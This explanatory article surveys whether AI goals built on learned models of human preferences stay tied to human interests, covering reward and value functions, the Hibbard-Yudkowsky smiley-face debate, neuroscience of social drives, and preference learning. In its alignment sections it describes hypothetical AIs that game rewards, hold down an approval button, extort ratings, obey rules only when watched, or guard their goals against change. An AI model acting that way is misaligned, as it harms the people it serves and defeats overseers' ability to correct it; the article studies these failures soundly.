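# Can an AI's goals stay tied to human interests if they rest on learned models of human preferences rather than innate drives?

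## What is the difference between an innate drive and a learned model of what people want?

An innate drive is a source of reward or punishment that is in place before any learning, as pain and hunger are. A learned model of what people want is a way to predict what they feel and want. When a stranger drops a rock on their toe, a person who sees it will often wince, and may even feel a twinge in their own toe, because of an innate drive. A machine that has only a learned model and watches through a camera can predict that the stranger is in pain, will sit down, and would welcome a bag of ice, without finding any of this unpleasant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue, have disagreed since at least 2001 about whether goals that rest on such a model can stay tied to human interests.

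The example of the rock and the toe comes from *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They guess that our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that imagining other people's feelings affected their own. An AI has no toes and no pain, so it can't use itself as a template and has to learn from scratch to model people as something unlike itself.

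### The parts of a system that learns from reward

A robot helping an old man in his garden might fetch ice when he drops a rock on his foot. Why would it do that?

Part of the answer is the robot's world model, which predicts what is the case and what will happen. It covers rocks and freezers as well as the man, and it predicts that his foot will swell and that ice will slow the swelling. The robot also has a preference model, either within the world model or separate from it, which has learned to predict what people want or would approve of. It might predict that the man would like ice, would hate an ambulance, and would rather the robot asked before touching him. All this is only prediction, and a burglar could use the same model to work out when the man will be too lame to chase him.

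A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning system and so shapes what it comes to want. Suppose the robot's engineers wrote a simple one that gives a point each time the man presses a button marked "thank you". According to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, innate drives serve as the reward function in people. Byrnes (2025) stresses in *Social drives 1* that reward in this sense is a signal inside the brain, not an object in the world. Cheese, for example, is not a reward, though eating it sets off reward signals in a hungry mouse.

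The point arrives only after the ice does. To choose a plan beforehand the robot needs a value function, the learned part that judges how good a plan or situation is. Engineers also call it the critic. In the simplest version the robot keeps a number V for the plan "fetch ice" and corrects it after each try:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received, and α, the learning rate, sets how much one experience changes V. If α is 0.1, V starts at 0 and the man presses the button every time, V is 0.1 after one try and about 0.65 after ten. If α is 0, V never changes, so the robot's likes and dislikes stay the same whatever happens to it. The full method, temporal-difference learning, also passes credit back to earlier actions, so the robot learns to value opening the freezer because it leads to the ice.

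Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, separates the process that updates desires from the one that updates the world model. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's world model but not their desires, whereas trying a new activity and loving it creates a new desire. Facts affect choices by changing what a person expects from a plan, but only if the person already cares about some of those consequences. Byrnes gives an extreme case in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. If engineers fixed the reward of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, at zero, it would emit random outputs forever and never take up a cause.

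This division is specific to one family of designs, reinforcement learning with a separate critic, and future systems may not have it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects beliefs and desires to be part of one large learned structure. If he is right, an engineer would have to find the desires before changing them.

Most of the dispute depends on the term "final goal", which means something a system pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The robot's final goal may be the man's comfort, with the ice as a means, or it may be the button press, with his comfort as a means. As long as comforting him is the surest way to get a button press, nobody could tell which goal the robot has by watching it. The reward does not settle which goal it has either. On Byrnes's account, a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good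 as an end in itself. Just before the point arrived, the robot was presumably registering the man's relief, his smile and his thumb on the button all at once.

### Two routes to concern for others

Engineers could try to make the robot care about the man by changing its reward function. They would replace the button with a signal triggered by his state, so that the robot loses points when he is distressed and gains points when he is relieved. Humans seem to work roughly like this. Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the drive that makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think the friend is suffering.

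In the other approach, the engineers let the robot learn about people by whatever method works. They then find the concept in its world model that represents what this man wants and make it the robot's final goal without using the reward function, for instance by making the critic rate it very highly. The robot then judges plans by the same model it uses to predict his wishes. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, calls the general approach "goal selection from learned knowledge."

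The two routes overlap because an innate drive also relies on learned models. A reward that depends on someone's distress needs something to detect the distress, and in people much of that detection is learned. An essay in the magazine Asterisk illustrates Byrnes's view of the brain with a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The hard-wired regions that issue the punishment, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, don't represent concepts such as "colleague" or "scientist", so learned circuits have to connect those concepts to the older signals. The innate part of the drive is the penalty attached to another person's distress.

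The routes differ in what happens later. A reward function keeps correcting the robot's desires for as long as learning continues, and it will remove good desires as readily as bad ones if they stop predicting reward. A goal that engineers have selected and protected isn't corrected this way, so any mistake in the selection stays. Byrnes sees a continuum between the two, depending on how long and in which situations the reward is allowed to keep shaping what the system wants.

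### What a lasting tie requires

The goal must point at the right thing from the start. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes proposes that engineers look inside a system for its concept of human flourishing and make that the goal. He then asks how they would know that the activity they had found represented human flourishing, and not a person saying those words, perhaps in a YouTube video. It is also unclear what the right thing is. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala finds the standard concept of preference insufficient as a definition of human values, and instead identifies them with the mental representations that encode the brain's value function.

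The tie between an AI's goals and human interests must also survive hard optimisation, a search through very many plans for the one that scores highest. A weak robot can get its button pressed only by being useful, but a strong one could hold the man's thumb down. Byrnes describes an AI with human feedback in its reward function that kidnaps people's families to extort good ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. Byrnes sees this as the ordinary result of learning, since a value function that predicts reward more and more accurately will come to include the reward function's loopholes.

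Finally, the tie must survive further learning. Suppose the robot does care about the man's comfort, but knocks the button by accident and collects a point. That point trains the critic to rate button-knocking more highly, and with enough repetition the new desire may displace the old. Engineers could prevent this by setting the critic's learning rate to zero, but they could hardly do the same to the world model, because a robot that can't learn new facts soon becomes much less useful. As the world model changes, a frozen goal can lose its meaning. If medicine one day lets the man switch off pain at will, or change his own wishes, "what he wants" may no longer refer to any one thing. This kind of problem is called an ontological shift, a change in the basic concepts with which a mind describes the world that leaves its old goals without a clear meaning. Byrnes describes the choice between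 shaping desires too much and too little as "pick your poison", and knows of no elegant way out.

### The older debate

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early proposal of this kind. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's for robots would not work, because laws are ambiguous and a super-intelligent lawyer would find the loopholes. He proposed that engineers instead build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as their innate emotional values. The learned model would serve as the reward function. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, including that a machine maximising average happiness might be reinforced when unhappy people died. He therefore wanted machines to value each person separately, as a mother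 values each of her children.

Yudkowsky was already arguing with Hibbard in a mailing-list message of December 2002. In a 2006 draft chapter, he asked whether such an AI would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied in June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human being, and that it would not mistake a smiley face for a human face. He added that since 2004 he had instead favoured recognition that kept learning, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised.

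Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, answered with two separate arguments. The first concerns the boundary of the concept "smile". A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. Any set of labelled photographs is consistent with a vast number of these sortings, including some that count the molecular smiley face as a smile. The arithmetic alone proves little, because the same numbers apply to every successful image classifier, which works because its learning method favours some generalisations over others. The second argument is that people reject the smiley face because of what they want the machine to do, and that nothing in the photographs conveys those wants.

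In his other argument, he grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers was the only way to produce smiles, but once it was strong it would fix people's faces into permanent smiles. This argument is the more damaging of the two because better recognition doesn't answer it. Hibbard later accepted something close to it in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he conceded that the AI would modify human beings to make them easier to satisfy, and called the smiley-face dispute moot. He was more hopeful about the learning itself. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he observed that people get good at knowing what others value after long closeness, and he thought it reasonable to expect as much of machines far more intelligent than people.

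Another idea at the time was to raise an AI in a loving family. *Detached Lever Fallacy*, also by Yudkowsky and from 2008, compares this to prying a control lever off an alien ship and expecting it to work on one's own ship. An animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has the coat, because it must also detect and respond to the cold. Similarly, when kind parents produce kind children, they do so by acting on machinery that evolution put there. An AI without that machinery could have the same childhood and grow up indifferent to people.

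The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the problem "value loading" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the timing was difficult because, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20* summarises, an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any humanly meaningful value, while a superintelligent one may resist having its motives changed. Bostrom contrasted two ways for a machine to acquire values from experience. In associative value accretion, it would start, as people appear to, with inborn machinery that forms new values in response to what happens to it. In value learning, it would keep a fixed criterion of what is valuable from the start, perhaps an indirect one such as "whatever these people would want", and would try to find out what meets it.

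The same guide quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had greatly overstated the difficulty. Davis argued that an AI able to manipulate people must already understand their morality, and he could not see why it would then be hard to get the AI to follow it. His first point is persuasive, but his second overlooks that the robot and the burglar may understand the old man equally well and still have different goals.

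### The main answers today

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that machines aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, which gives them a reason to ask and to accept correction. Herd would choose a goal from the concepts a system has already learned, and leans towards the modest goal of doing what its operators mean and checking with them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) argues that the choice of reward function is by far the most important point of intervention, and uses human social drives as a starting point without proposing to copy them whole. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem might be solved with many decades of work and unlimited retries, but that humanity has neither. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has grown more hopeful because of the maternal instinct,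 which, according to Asterisk's account of his reasoning, lets a baby strongly control a more intelligent and more powerful mother.

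## How do innate drives lead people to care about one another?

A mother who hears her baby cry usually wants the crying to stop before she has worked out what is wrong, because the sound itself is unpleasant to her. But most people are also pained by the thought of a friend in trouble on another continent, whom they can't hear. An account of human concern has to explain both cases. Byrnes (2024) proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and revised it in a preprint of the same title (2026). The account rests partly on established neuroscience and partly on guesswork.

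### From a face to a friend's feelings

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts life nearly blank and builds a world model from experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has wiring largely fixed by genes and produces the rewards and punishments of the innate drives.

This division creates a difficulty because genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent a learned thought such as "my friend is sad". Experience arranges the cells that produce the pattern, and the arrangement differs from one child to the next. Byrnes compares the contents of the cortex to a vast table of unlabelled entries, in which pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with some degree of confidence. Cognitive scientists call this difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

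Fear of spiders raises the same difficulty in a simpler form. The brainstem has its own crude visual system, which reacts to things that skitter, so it will react to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that keeps still. When it reacts, the body tenses. A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, learns to predict this tension from whatever the cortex is representing. It corrects itself by the size of its error, much as the robot in the garden corrected V. After enough encounters, it has learned which cortical patterns go with spiders, including the one for the word "spider", and its output can set off the tension by itself. This is why people jump when someone mentions a spider behind them, even though their genes never specified which neurons would represent spiders.

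The predictor could easily link fright to the wrong thing, such as Taylor Swift if the person is daydreaming about her when the spider appears. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto the spider, and by letting the predictor learn only while the person is attending to what they see.

Byrnes applies the same mechanism to other people. The brainstem has crude detectors for faces, voices and the human gait, and he supposes that they turn on a signal for "thinking of another person". A predictor then turns on the same signal when someone thinks of a person who isn't present.

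Suppose Ruth sees that her friend Tom is upset. A "thinking of another person" signal briefly draws her attention away from her own bodily feelings, such as her heartbeat and her aching back. Her cortex still has a learned model of what feelings are like, but for a fraction of a second her body no longer constrains it. The model settles on whichever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom. One of her predictors has learned from her own life that the resulting cortical pattern goes with displeasure, so it signals displeasure. Her steering subsystem now receives this signal together with the "thinking of another person" signal, and it can treat the pair as meaning that the other person seems unhappy.

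This predictor has to stop learning during that moment. Otherwise, because nothing in Ruth's body matches Tom's unhappiness, its errors would gradually train it to stop responding to him. Byrnes therefore has it learn only when Ruth is attending to her own feelings.

He calls this a transient empathetic simulation but warns that even that name may be too grand, since Ruth only needs to have learned to associate the way Tom looks with a kind of feeling, without taking his perspective. The mechanism also works only for feelings. If she imagines that Tom is looking at a saxophone, her steering subsystem can't use that information, because it has signals for pain and arousal but none for saxophones.

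### Sympathy, approval and their opposites

Tom's apparent feelings still have to become a reward or punishment for Ruth. In the circuit that Byrnes proposes, this depends on two more quantities. One is a value for how far she regards him as a friend or an enemy. The other is her physiological arousal on noticing him, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. A simplified version is:

reward to Ruth = arousal × friendliness × Tom's apparent pleasure

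If Ruth's friendliness toward Tom is +1 and his apparent pleasure is −1, his unhappiness punishes her. If Tom is an enemy, with friendliness at −1, the same unhappiness rewards her. When arousal is close to zero, she feels little either way, which Byrnes guesses is true of some psychopaths.

*Social drives 1* sorts this circuit's output into four kinds, by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

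| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their happiness is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval Reward: it is pleasant when they like you or what you are doing, and unpleasant when they don't |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant and their happiness unpleasant | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them is pleasant |

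Sympathy Reward makes Ruth want to fix whatever has upset Tom. It also makes her glad to hear that his operation went well, even if he is in a hospital two hundred miles away. In Byrnes's example of Approval Reward, someone important says something confusing, and an hour later you realise that it was a compliment. That thought alone gives you immediate pleasure.

A single circuit can produce both sympathy and the desire for approval because it often fires when someone is paying attention to you. A person who catches your eye, turns to face you or says "hey" sets off detectors in your brainstem, and is nearly always thinking about you at that moment. Much of the pleasure or displeasure that the circuit picks up is therefore about you, so you learn to want people's good opinion as well as their happiness. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people crave admiration without being especially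 kind. If a person's arousal responds only to direct attention, the circuit will rarely fire when they see a stranger in difficulty.

Even in a kind person, the drive is less closely tied to other people's interests than its name suggests, because it responds to how they seem to be doing. Ruth can ease her discomfort by helping Tom, but also by looking away, deciding that he brought his trouble on himself, or persuading herself that he is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend than that they look away. He attributes their attention partly to Approval Reward, since it is pleasant to imagine others admiring one's compassion.

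Sympathy can also go too far, giving people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually outweighs this motive. On his account, then, much of our respect for what other people want, as opposed to our concern for how they feel, comes from wanting them to think well of us.

### Pride, and good conduct when nobody is watching

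Byrnes (2025) says in *Social drives 2* that approval plays an enormous part in daily life. A teenager whose friends admire baggy jeans can feel a faint version of their approval by putting on a pair and imagining that those friends can see. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine others seeing them like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the feeling they get is pride.

He also thinks it shapes what people take to be their real desires, because thinking about oneself is closely linked to thinking about how one looks to others. For example, a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and whose friends admire the outdoors, will see the walks as what they truly want and the reading as a bad habit. If the friends were bookish, the person would see it the other way around.

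The same habit can keep people honest in private. Someone who could cheat a friend with no risk of discovery will often feel bad about it anyway, because the situation resembles others in which people did find out. Believing that nobody will ever know doesn't immediately remove the feeling, just as a good seal doesn't make it comfortable to sit on a box with a giant spider inside. Byrnes claims only that this has some influence on behavior, perhaps a very small one, and he is most confident of it in the short term.

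Byrnes contrasts this with a robot in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025). An engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices the robot following rules. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following rules, and to have no objection to breaking them when she can't see. The robot's reward depends on what she sees it do, whereas in people, on his theory, the reward function also responds to thoughts, so merely planning to cheat can bring on the punishment.

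Many alignment researchers expect capable AI agents to protect their goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting it, because it will probably stop working on a cure if it stops wanting one. People, by contrast, are often quite relaxed about changes in their own values, and may describe them as growing up. Byrnes thinks this is because our wishes about our own desires come mostly from Approval Reward, so we want to have whatever desires would impress our friends and idols. If they admire open-mindedness, a change of heart feels like progress. Approval Reward doesn't guarantee good values, because people whose idols are ruthless may feel the same pride in becoming ruthless.

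### What the experiments support

Byrnes regards his account of the two-part brain, the crude detectors and the predictors as solid. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the brief simulation. He calls the social circuits he builds from these parts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Asterisk describes some findings that fit this picture. In a 2023 Nature paper, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If the cortex is a general learner, these regions are where one would expect to find many special-purpose circuits. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when mice are reunited. But as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend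 and enemy.

There is also behavioural evidence from rats. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a free rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a tube that only the free rat could open unaided. After daily sessions for 12 days, 23 of the 30 free rats were opening the door within several minutes. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, which had an empty tube, a toy rat in the tube, or an empty tube with another rat behind a screen. Nine rats kept opening the door for weeks when the cagemate could escape only into a separate arena. When a second tube contained five chocolate chips, the free rats opened both tubes about equally fast and left an average of 1.5 chips for their cagemate.

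It is unclear whether the rats want to help or want company. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* objects that the rats in the separate-arena test had already learned to open the door when doing so brought company. Silberberg and colleagues ran the test with inexperienced rats, which took significantly longer to open the door when no contact followed. Habit may also play a part, since the rats in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* freed a companion over a series of trials and then kept opening the box when it was empty.

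Rats probably help each other because a companion's distress upsets them. The best evidence that they aren't simply seeking company comes from *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*. Rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, failed to free their trapped cagemates but still opened a tube to get chocolate. If they had simply wanted company, they should have opened both. The paper also cites an experiment in which rats opened a door for a companion stuck in a pool of water but left it shut when the pool was dry.

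That is roughly what Sympathy Reward requires. It doesn't show that the rat wants its companion to be well, and Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept that the rats may act to end their own distress. The experiments also don't test for empathetic simulation, and Byrnes concedes that a rat might simply find the squeaks of a happy rat rewarding.

The psychologist Daniel Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) sets out the empathy-altruism hypothesis. It holds that empathic concern, which includes feelings such as sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The rival view is that people help only to gain relief or some other benefit for themselves.

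In 1981, Batson and colleagues tested whether people help out of concern for others or only to relieve their own distress. Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and the experimenters asked whether they would take her place. Some students would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. The experimenters also led some of them to believe that Elaine shared their values, to raise their concern for her. Students who felt little concern mostly left when they could. Most of those who felt a lot of concern offered to take the shocks even when they were free to leave, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop feeling upset.

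Critics replied that people who walk out still remember Elaine. Robert Cialdini and colleagues later argued that people help those with whom they feel a sense of oneness, so the help isn't purely for someone else. The experiment still counts against the simplest selfish explanation. It is also compatible with Byrnes's theory, even though that theory involves rewards. Ruth may have come to want Tom to be well because she felt relief when other people recovered in the past, but her final goal now can be his being well rather than her own relief.

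### The borrowed brain

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that people wince at someone else's pain because they use their own brains as a template for other people's. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest how this could have evolved. Early humans lived among allies and rivals and needed to predict who would betray them. Natural selection could have met that need by adding a mode in which a person takes on someone else's knowledge and preferences and sees what thoughts follow. In their account, this mode was not fully separated from the person's own feelings, so people felt some of the pain they imagined.

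Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI systems by adjusting the numbers in a neural network little by little to reduce its errors, can't use the shortcut because the network doesn't start out with a humanlike brain. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human kindness to the blood in a human arm. A robot arm works perfectly well without blood, which human arms need because of how evolution builds them. They admit that their story is oversimplified. It also shows only that a machine could predict people without feeling for them, so concern might still arise in some other way.

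In Byrnes's theory, people also reuse predictors trained on their own feelings, but he doesn't think this would last if it were only a side effect of learning about themselves. Each time Ruth winces at someone else's hurt toe, her own toe turns out to be fine, so her brain should learn from the error and stop making her wince. *Against empathy-by-default* makes this argument in reply to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In 2023, Millidge argued that empathy didn't need to evolve separately, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will naturally apply those predictions to other people. Byrnes answers that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. Tofu and feta look much alike, for example, but many people love one and dislike the other.

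Byrnes's theory addresses this problem by adding a pause in learning while Ruth thinks about Tom. Schadenfreude is another reason to suspect that more than leakage is involved, since leakage alone would make an enemy's pain hurt us too. If Millidge is right, an AI might pick up some concern for people without anyone designing it in. Byrnes, Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should count on this.

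### Innate, learned or institutional?

Experience clearly shapes much of human concern, even if its core is innate, as all of this assumes. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), also by Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, used white rats and a black-and-white strain. Ten of 12 white rats freed white strangers, but only 4 of 16 freed black-and-white strangers. After white rats had lived with one black-and-white rat for two weeks, 8 of 12 freed black-and-white strangers. The researchers then had black-and-white mothers raise white pups from birth. As adults, 5 of 8 of these white rats freed black-and-white strangers, but only 1 of 8 freed a white stranger. The groups were small, and the fostered rats were unusually anxious. Still, rats seem to learn whom to help, even if they inherit a drive to help.

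People can also learn to care about a particular person. Psychologists at the University of Southern California paired someone's joy with a reward for the participants. The participants came to care more about that person and, according to USC Dornsife, still did after the rewards stopped. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because he suggests that people may come to see someone as more of a "friend" if good things happen when that person is around. The participants had presumably felt sympathy for others all their lives, so the experiment can't show whether reward could create concern from nothing.

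Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives learning a much larger role. They hold that genes supply only simple rewards, for things like sugar or a warm touch. In their view, values develop from these rewards as "shards", which are learned influences on decisions that become active in situations like the ones that brought reward. A toddler who gets food, hugs and games from cheerful people might come to want people to be cheerful, without any special circuit for sympathy. Pope and Turner doubt that genes could hard-wire concern for a friend's sadness, because genes can't locate the concept "my friend is sad", which is the same difficulty that Byrnes began with.

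Byrnes proposes the predictors and the brief simulation to get around that difficulty. He also argues for a dedicated drive on the grounds that the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward. If concern for others came only from rewards like hugs and food, it should fade for people who will never provide them, yet people grieve for distant strangers. Pope and Turner could answer that old habits of concern are slow to fade, or that people with such concern act to preserve it. Both sides think that people learn most of their values from experience, but they disagree about whether simple rewards are enough to direct those values towards other people.

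Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, attributes much of how people treat one another to institutions. Communities classify conduct as acceptable or unacceptable, and neighbours, employers and courts punish what is unacceptable. She and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell compare instructions to an AI with employment contracts, which never cover every situation. An employer who asks a worker to carry boxes across a room needn't add that the worker should not knock over a vase in the way, because shared norms and the prospect of blame already discourage it. On this view, much of what looks like kindness is conduct that institutions define and enforce.

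History gives this some support. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the Christian belief in human equality before God played a real part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity would have ended it no matter how history had gone. They add that culture had this effect by acting on human brains in particular, and that another species would have responded differently to the same events.

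Byrnes argues that people absorb a culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they are choosy about it. Thirteen-year-olds copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds, whom they admire, and ignore those of forty-year-olds, who have far more power to reward and punish them. Institutions also depend on people who mostly want to do the approved thing. Byrnes thinks it would be hopeless to design a government on the assumption that everyone in it is a potential thief, including the firm that installs the burglar alarms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes the compatible argument that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that they pass norms on.

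It is less clear that approval can explain how enforcement begins. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that punishing a cheat wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of good values, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes answered with an example of two sisters, one who wants pizza and one who argues for sushi. The sushi-lover is making her sister's evening worse, so her sister comes to see her somewhat more as an "enemy" and gets angry. Once everyone has learned that people get angry at what they oppose, someone can display anger to show an admired friend what they value. Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out the mechanism behind the first shift towards "enemy".

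In 2018, Daniel Sznycer and colleagues studied pride in ten small-scale societies and found that the acts people expected to be proud of closely matched the ones their neighbours said they would value in someone else. Sznycer, quoted by Estrada in a report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes pride as "an internal reward" that draws people towards such acts. The match in so many separate societies suggests that humans share an innate mechanism for pride, although people might instead learn what to be proud of entirely from the praise and scorn they grow up with.

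## How does a machine learn what people want, and what can behaviour not tell it?

A machine has to infer what people want from evidence, mostly what they do, what they write, and which of two things they say they prefer. This evidence is plentiful, and machines already predict many human choices well. But very different wants can produce the same behaviour, and collecting more examples of it doesn't always show which wants produced it.

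### Learning from what people do

Suppose the robot in the garden notices that the old man walks to the shop each morning along the canal, although the road over the hill is shorter. To find out why, it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). This method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it.

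The robot first needs a rule that connects wants to choices. Researchers most often use one called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

The number β measures how reliable the person's choices are. If β is 0, the man picks his route at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always taking the best one.

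The robot then gives a weight to each feature of a route, such as its length or the amount of climbing. It predicts which routes the man would take if those weights described his preferences, and compares them with the routes he takes. If he climbs less than predicted, it makes the weight on climbing more negative and tries again. It stops when the predicted routes have the same average distance and climbing as the real ones.

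Inferring preferences from behaviour works well for some everyday choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Engineers could train a machine to copy what people do without having it learn what they want, but such a machine can fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust mention an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of simulated four-legged "ants". An ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, while one that had learned a reward function developed a new crawling gait.

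### Learning from comparisons

People can't demonstrate everything they want, but they can often recognise it. In preference learning, they compare two things, such as two answers from a chatbot, and say which is better. Engineers then train a preference model that gives each answer a score, r, and adjust it until the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

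P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), so people would be expected to prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with two options and β set to 1. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is still the common model in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, engineers first fit the score and then adjust a language model to produce answers that score well.

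Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that comparisons reveal these differences only for the range of options that people compared. Scores fitted to comparisons of cake recipes, for example, are a poor guide to medical advice. Within that range, the method can work very well for one person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that if the person really chooses as the formula describes, enough comparisons will recover their scores, except for a constant added to all of them.

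The method works less well when engineers pool many people's answers. Suppose a care home asks each resident to choose between walnut cake and plain sponge, and 60% choose walnut. This could mean that everyone mildly prefers walnut, with a score gap of about 0.4. It could also mean that two thirds of the residents prefer walnut more strongly, with a gap of 2.2, and choose it nine times in ten, while the other third are allergic to nuts and almost never choose it, with a gap of 10 in favour of sponge. In the second case, the average gap is about 1.9 in favour of sponge, so serving walnut cake would do more harm than good.

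*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the general result that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons. The standard formula hides this problem because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it assumes that everyone shares one set of underlying preferences. Researchers can reduce the problem by modelling people separately, if they know who gave which answer.

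Asking someone to choose between two options also produces an answer when they have no preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises machine learning for forcing people to choose in such cases. The preference model then treats the forced choice like any other.

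### What a language model picks up from text

A large language model learns a lot about what people want before anyone asks it to compare two answers. It trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and it can better predict how a quarrel or a letter of complaint will continue if it has learned what the people involved want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words, such as "helpful" and "honest", by learning how people use them. These concepts involve more than a ranking of options. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then decide whether the act made it easier.

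Text also contains people's reasons. A shop's records might show that a woman bought a cake, while she writes in her diary that she bought one again and wishes she hadn't. Such writing is valuable evidence, but people also write excuses and flattery, and they leave a lot out.

### The woman who eats cake every day

Suppose this woman eats a slice of cake every day. A machine built to help her could explain this in at least three ways.

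| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | She plans well | Eats cake every day | Find her a better bakery |
| Good health | She plans badly and gives in to temptation | Eats cake every day | Keep cake out of the house |
| Never to eat cake | She always errs and picks what she likes least | Eats cake every day | Overrule her choices |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that watching her for longer doesn't settle the matter. They divide a person into a reward function R, which covers what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π:

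p(R) = π

Even if a machine knows a person's policy π perfectly, and so can predict what she would do in any situation, it cannot rule out any reward function R as a description of what she wants. For any R, there is some planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that produces her behaviour, even if that planner ignores R and does what she does anyway. Behaviour therefore fixes only which pairs of R and planner are possible. If the machine has nothing else to go on, then whatever it does for her, there is some R under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

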